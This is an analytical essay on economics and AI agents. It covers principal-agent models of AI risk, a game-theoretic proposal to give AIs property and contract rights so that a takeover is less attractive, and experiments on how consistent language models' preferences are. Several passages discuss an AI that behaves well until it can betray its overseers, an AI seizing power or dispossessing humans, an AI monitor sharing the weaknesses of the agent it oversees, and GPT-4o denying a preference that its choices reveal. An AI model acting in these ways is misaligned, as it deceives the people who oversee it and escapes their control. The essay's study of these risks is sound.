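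In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it did not, because AIs could collect ordinary rents until they had more influence over the future than humans did, and might then use that influence against humans. Principal-agent models measure how much an agent extracts from its job, but leave out what it does with the money. For example, the harm is not an agency rent if an employee saves up for a gun and shoots the employer.

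AIs might not earn even ordinary rents. Wei Dai pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that in one standard model, where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agent gets no rent. They then changed their text to claim only that AIs could earn rents. Since AIs are easy to copy, competition between them might keep rents low, which supports Hanson's argument, but only if the copies compete. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes them harder to manage, and Yudkowsky had warned about such coordination in 2008.

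Carlier and Davidson also doubted that Hanson could learn much about very intelligent agents from the literature. They searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an unforeseen catastrophe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had started from the more realistic premise that contracts between people usually fail to cover every contingency, and had proposed the economics of incomplete contracts as a guide to aligning AI.

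In the comments, Hanson called the criticism generic, since one can object to the assumptions of any theory. He argued that agency models are supposed to describe real employers, who are often unaware of what their employees can do. He also denied claiming that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano, and said he had only put the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. His reply repeats his 2008 defence of simple models. The defence is weaker here because a model that assumes perfect foresight leaves out the most important factor when the danger is an action that nobody foresaw.

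The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that human agents also betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and that the losses Hanson describes stay modest only if institutions or rivals prevent this. The child monarch with a brilliant adviser is safe only if someone would punish the adviser for seizing the throne. Carlier and Davidson note that guards have killed the kings they were protecting. They also thought that people would stop using AIs that they could not hold to contracts. But people would have to discover the problem in time, and an AI that planned to betray them would have good reason to behave until it was ready.

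People who don't share Hanson's optimism can still use economists' tools. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The paper argues that economists who study incentive design had already defined the kinds of subversion that AI researchers recently gave new names.

An AI may have agency problems of its own. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considered an AI that wants only to make paperclips and could gain power by creating another AI that specialises in acquiring it. The new AI might then take the resources for itself. The first AI therefore has the same control problem that humans have with AIs, and may choose not to create the second. But it no longer has this reason to hold back if it can reliably give its offshoots its own goals,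 or can become more powerful without creating any.

### Giving AIs property and contract rights

To protect humans, Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Under present law, a company owns its AI and everything the AI earns, and can delete it at will, so an AI with goals of its own has little to lose by rebelling. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

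Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts, such as a vaccine in return for computing time, because no court could enforce a treaty after one side had destroyed the other. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But with a discount factor of δ per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, they can discount the future by up to about 20% a year. If they trade weekly, the limit is about 3%, and beyond it no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs only for illustration, but with any discounting, small gains have to come often to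 outweigh a large prize.

AIs may also come to gain more from attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, so no other AI could punish an attack, and peace depends entirely on the gains from trade with humans. An AI that could replace human workers with copies of itself would lose little by ending that trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if human labour lost its value to AIs. They also oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their workings private, since any of these could destabilise the peace.

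Even a very powerful AI might prefer a bargain if fighting would destroy enough resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40%. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning were 95%, it would expect 76% from a war and humans would expect 4%, so both would do better with a split that left humans between 4% and 24%. This resembles Hanson's prediction that humans would keep a small share, but the most humans could demand approaches zero as the AI becomes more certain to win and war becomes less destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might keep war destructive by building an automatic system that destroys valuable resources after an AI takeover.

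They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from humans who depended on one another.

It is also unclear who would build AIs with these rights. AXRP's episode 44 (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, raises the question of whether companies could profit from building them. Companies now spend heavily on training because they own what their AIs earn, and they would have less reason to spend if the AIs kept the money.

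Property rights also depend on who makes the law. Hanson noted in *Prefer Law to Values* that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper. Salib and Goldstein take no strong position on whether AIs should have political rights. If AIs could vote and outnumbered humans, they could legally tax land so heavily that people with no other income would have to give up their land.

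## How closely present AI systems behave like economic agents

In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research as an attempt to build *homo economicus*. Most of today's leading AI systems run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them to be helpful. Developers don't write a utility function for them, so researchers have to infer their preferences from their choices, often with experiments that economists designed for people.

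### Consistency of choice

In the usual revealed-preference test, a subject repeatedly divides a budget between two goods while the prices change. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend. When meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. When the prices swap, she buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Both times she could have bought the other basket for 80 points. Each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other one, so no utility function that rises with quantity fits both choices.

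Economists score such contradictions with the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. A subject who never contradicts herself scores 1. The shopper scores 0.8 because she spent 100 points when, judging by her other choice, she could have had something at least as good for 80.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model made choices about investments, the timing of payments, sharing money with a stranger, and food. Its average score was at least 0.997 in all four areas, while people doing the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. When the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left every budget unchanged, the model's averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, a larger drop than people showed. In the task of sharing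 money with a stranger, it even tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive.

Later work makes the high scores look less impressive. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With three or more goods, a subject can pass every pairwise check and still have circular preferences, like Omohundro's traveller, whereas with two goods any such circle includes a direct contradiction between two choices. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as, say, an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and the results depend on the prompt, the model and even its version.

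Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. This is far more often than they would by guessing among many options, but an expected-utility maximiser would always name it.

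Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which keeps a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference. But it also hides the habit, because a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the habit directly by offering twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. On a scale where 1 means treating the two labels equally, nine models scored below 0.1.

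That quirk does no harm when the portfolios are identical. Once Buchanan and Foster had corrected for it, every model reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and circular preferences were rare. But the models did badly on a test of whether they ignore irrelevant options. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than another on the menu changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, which it should not do. Scores for resisting this effect ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so the effect matters mainly when two options are nearly tied. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the test measured their snap judgements rather than what they would choose after reasoning.

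Larger problems appear when a model has to put a price on things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller's or tenant's tastes to six models and asked what that person would pay. For example, suppose a model judges that a traveller would pay up to $260 for a room listed at $200, and up to $330 for one listed at $250. The first room then leaves the traveller $60 better off, and the second $80. A consistent model should also judge that the traveller would prefer the second room until its price rose by $20.

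Ford and colleagues found that the two ways of asking often gave different answers. Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of the comparisons showed a statistically clear disagreement, and between 2% and 12.5% favoured opposite options. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the hotel answers by 19% to 45% of the typical price, although the errors for flights and apartments were only 2% to 6%. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about their own. People also give inconsistent prices, and the study did not test any people for comparison. But an AI that shops for someone needs to make this kind of judgement, and the wording of the question could change which room it books.

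### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Economists normally assume that someone who prefers an outcome will make some effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models. The models chose between outcomes consistently enough that rankings fitted to some of their choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

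A sponsor's promise to fund a highly ranked outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work produced after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. Their work got worse when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring promises.

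One possible explanation is that developers train models to do every task well, whatever the reward. That would suit employers but weaken any plan to influence AIs by paying them. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace through contracts requires AIs that want what humans offer enough to change their behaviour. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence of that. However, Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. The preferences may therefore affect some behaviour without affecting effort.

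Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They split the average error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

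In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

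Their measure supports a narrower claim, because it gives variance as a share of the error, and the larger models made fewer errors overall. If training reduces bias faster than variance, incoherence rises even as the model gets better at reaching the intended result. This is compatible with the large models in *Utility Engineering* having more consistent preferences. The rise in incoherence also matters less to an economist than it might seem, because markets cope better with random mistakes than with shared ones.

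### Buying, selling and running a shop

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found a shared mistake of this kind. Their Microsoft team built a simulated market where AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for restaurants or contractors. An order is worth twice the usual price of the requested items if it meets all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. If a meal usually costs $20, the customer gains $22 when the agent buys the right one for $18 and loses $15 when it buys the wrong one for $15.

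When the researchers gave the shopping agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. But with an ordinary search, longer lists of results led the agents to make worse choices. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More options can't make *Homo economicus* worse off, because he can ignore the extra ones without effort. Most of the AI shoppers contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

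All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If most shoppers use such agents, restaurants will gain more from answering first than from improving the food or lowering the price. This is the kind of shared error that Hadfield and Koh warned about, so an economist modelling such a market would need to know how many different models the agents run on. Hadfield and Koh also ask what new institutions such markets would need. Requiring sellers to submit offers by a deadline, then showing the buyer all the offers at once, would remove the reward for speed.

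In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's Claude model ran a small real-world shop for staff. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, which used newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a procedure that made the AI check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

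The shopkeeper was still easy to fool. When an employee reported a theft, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive after another employee claimed without evidence that their whole department had voted for a name he had suggested. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

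Anthropic had also appointed an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. In economic terms, Anthropic was trying to solve a principal-agent problem by adding a monitor, but the monitor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

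Bargaining went more smoothly in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long office market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents with $100 each then negotiated on their behalf. The agents made 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees handed over the goods themselves, so the experiment shows that AIs can reach agreements, but not whether they would keep them without human enforcement.

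### Selfishness, risk and training

Hanson's default agent is selfish and risk-neutral as well as consistent, and present models fit those assumptions less well. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk. The researchers described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation of that return, and β measures aversion to risk. Their estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for one model, Qwen 3 8B, to 0.0114 for another, Ministral 3 8B. Take a safe portfolio with μ = 6 and σ = 10, and a riskier one with μ = 10 and σ = 25. Using the lower β, the safe portfolio scores 5.6 and the riskier one 7.8. With the higher β, they score 4.4 and 1.7. A client who gave no instructions about risk would therefore tend to get a different investment depending on which company's model they used.

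The evidence on selfishness is mixed. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 share money with a stranger, its choices implied a weight of 0.512 on its own payment, where 0.5 is even-handed and people averaged 0.735. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Neither result is much evidence of what a more independent AI would want, because GPT-3.5 had been told to act as a human decision maker and GPT-4o was choosing between written descriptions with nothing at stake.

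Developers can also change these preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to be either almost risk-neutral or more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to copy the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in situations outside the training data. Present systems' attitudes to risk therefore depend partly on how developers train them, so an economist could learn more about those attitudes from the training methods than from assuming a default.

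One finding resembles Omohundro's prediction that AIs would protect their goals. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, larger models objected more to reversals of the preferences they held most strongly. But the researchers found no sign of models actively resisting such changes.

None of these experiments tests Omohundro's main argument, because none of the models could redesign itself. They also don't test Hanson's prediction about what competition would favour, since no model's survival depended on its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models got larger, and suspect this is because they learn from overlapping text. Systems that learn more from long practice at earning rewards, and less from human writing, could end up with quite different preferences, so consistent choices by today's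 models don't establish how later ones will behave.

### Hanson's list of traits today

Several traits Hanson wanted economists to add for AIs are now routine. A model is a file of numbers, so its developer can copy it, keep a backup and run many copies at once. Operators can also choose faster hardware or set how long a model reasons before it answers. But backing up the model alone would not save much of what an agent like Anthropic's shopkeeper learns on the job, because that information is stored in outside records such as its customer database.

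Hanson imagined AIs shopping for improvements to their own minds. Trade in mind parts exists only in a limited form, because people still decide what to share and reuse. None of the agents in these market experiments shopped for such an improvement.

Researchers can partly read a model's internals. When a developer has published a model's weights, they can see the scores the model gives each possible answer before it picks one, as Buchanan and Foster did. Mazeika and colleagues predicted models' preferences from their internal activity, with more success in larger models. Such predictions could help check whether an AI is honest about what it wants. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, yet its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

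Hanson also wanted AIs to reveal their minds to prove that they were committed to a deal. Most commercial models still can't do this because their internals are hidden from outsiders, and the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* could judge each other only by their messages. Even full access might not be enough, because a model that ranks keeping a promise above breaking it might still break it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings had little effect on how they worked.

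An operator can log every message an AI agent sends and every purchase it makes, but usually can't trace a belief or habit to its source in the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to choose the midpoint when Chen and colleagues worded prices in a less familiar way. They guessed that it had learned this from phrases such as "50-50 split", which are common in writing about how to divide things, but they had no way to trace the habit to its source.
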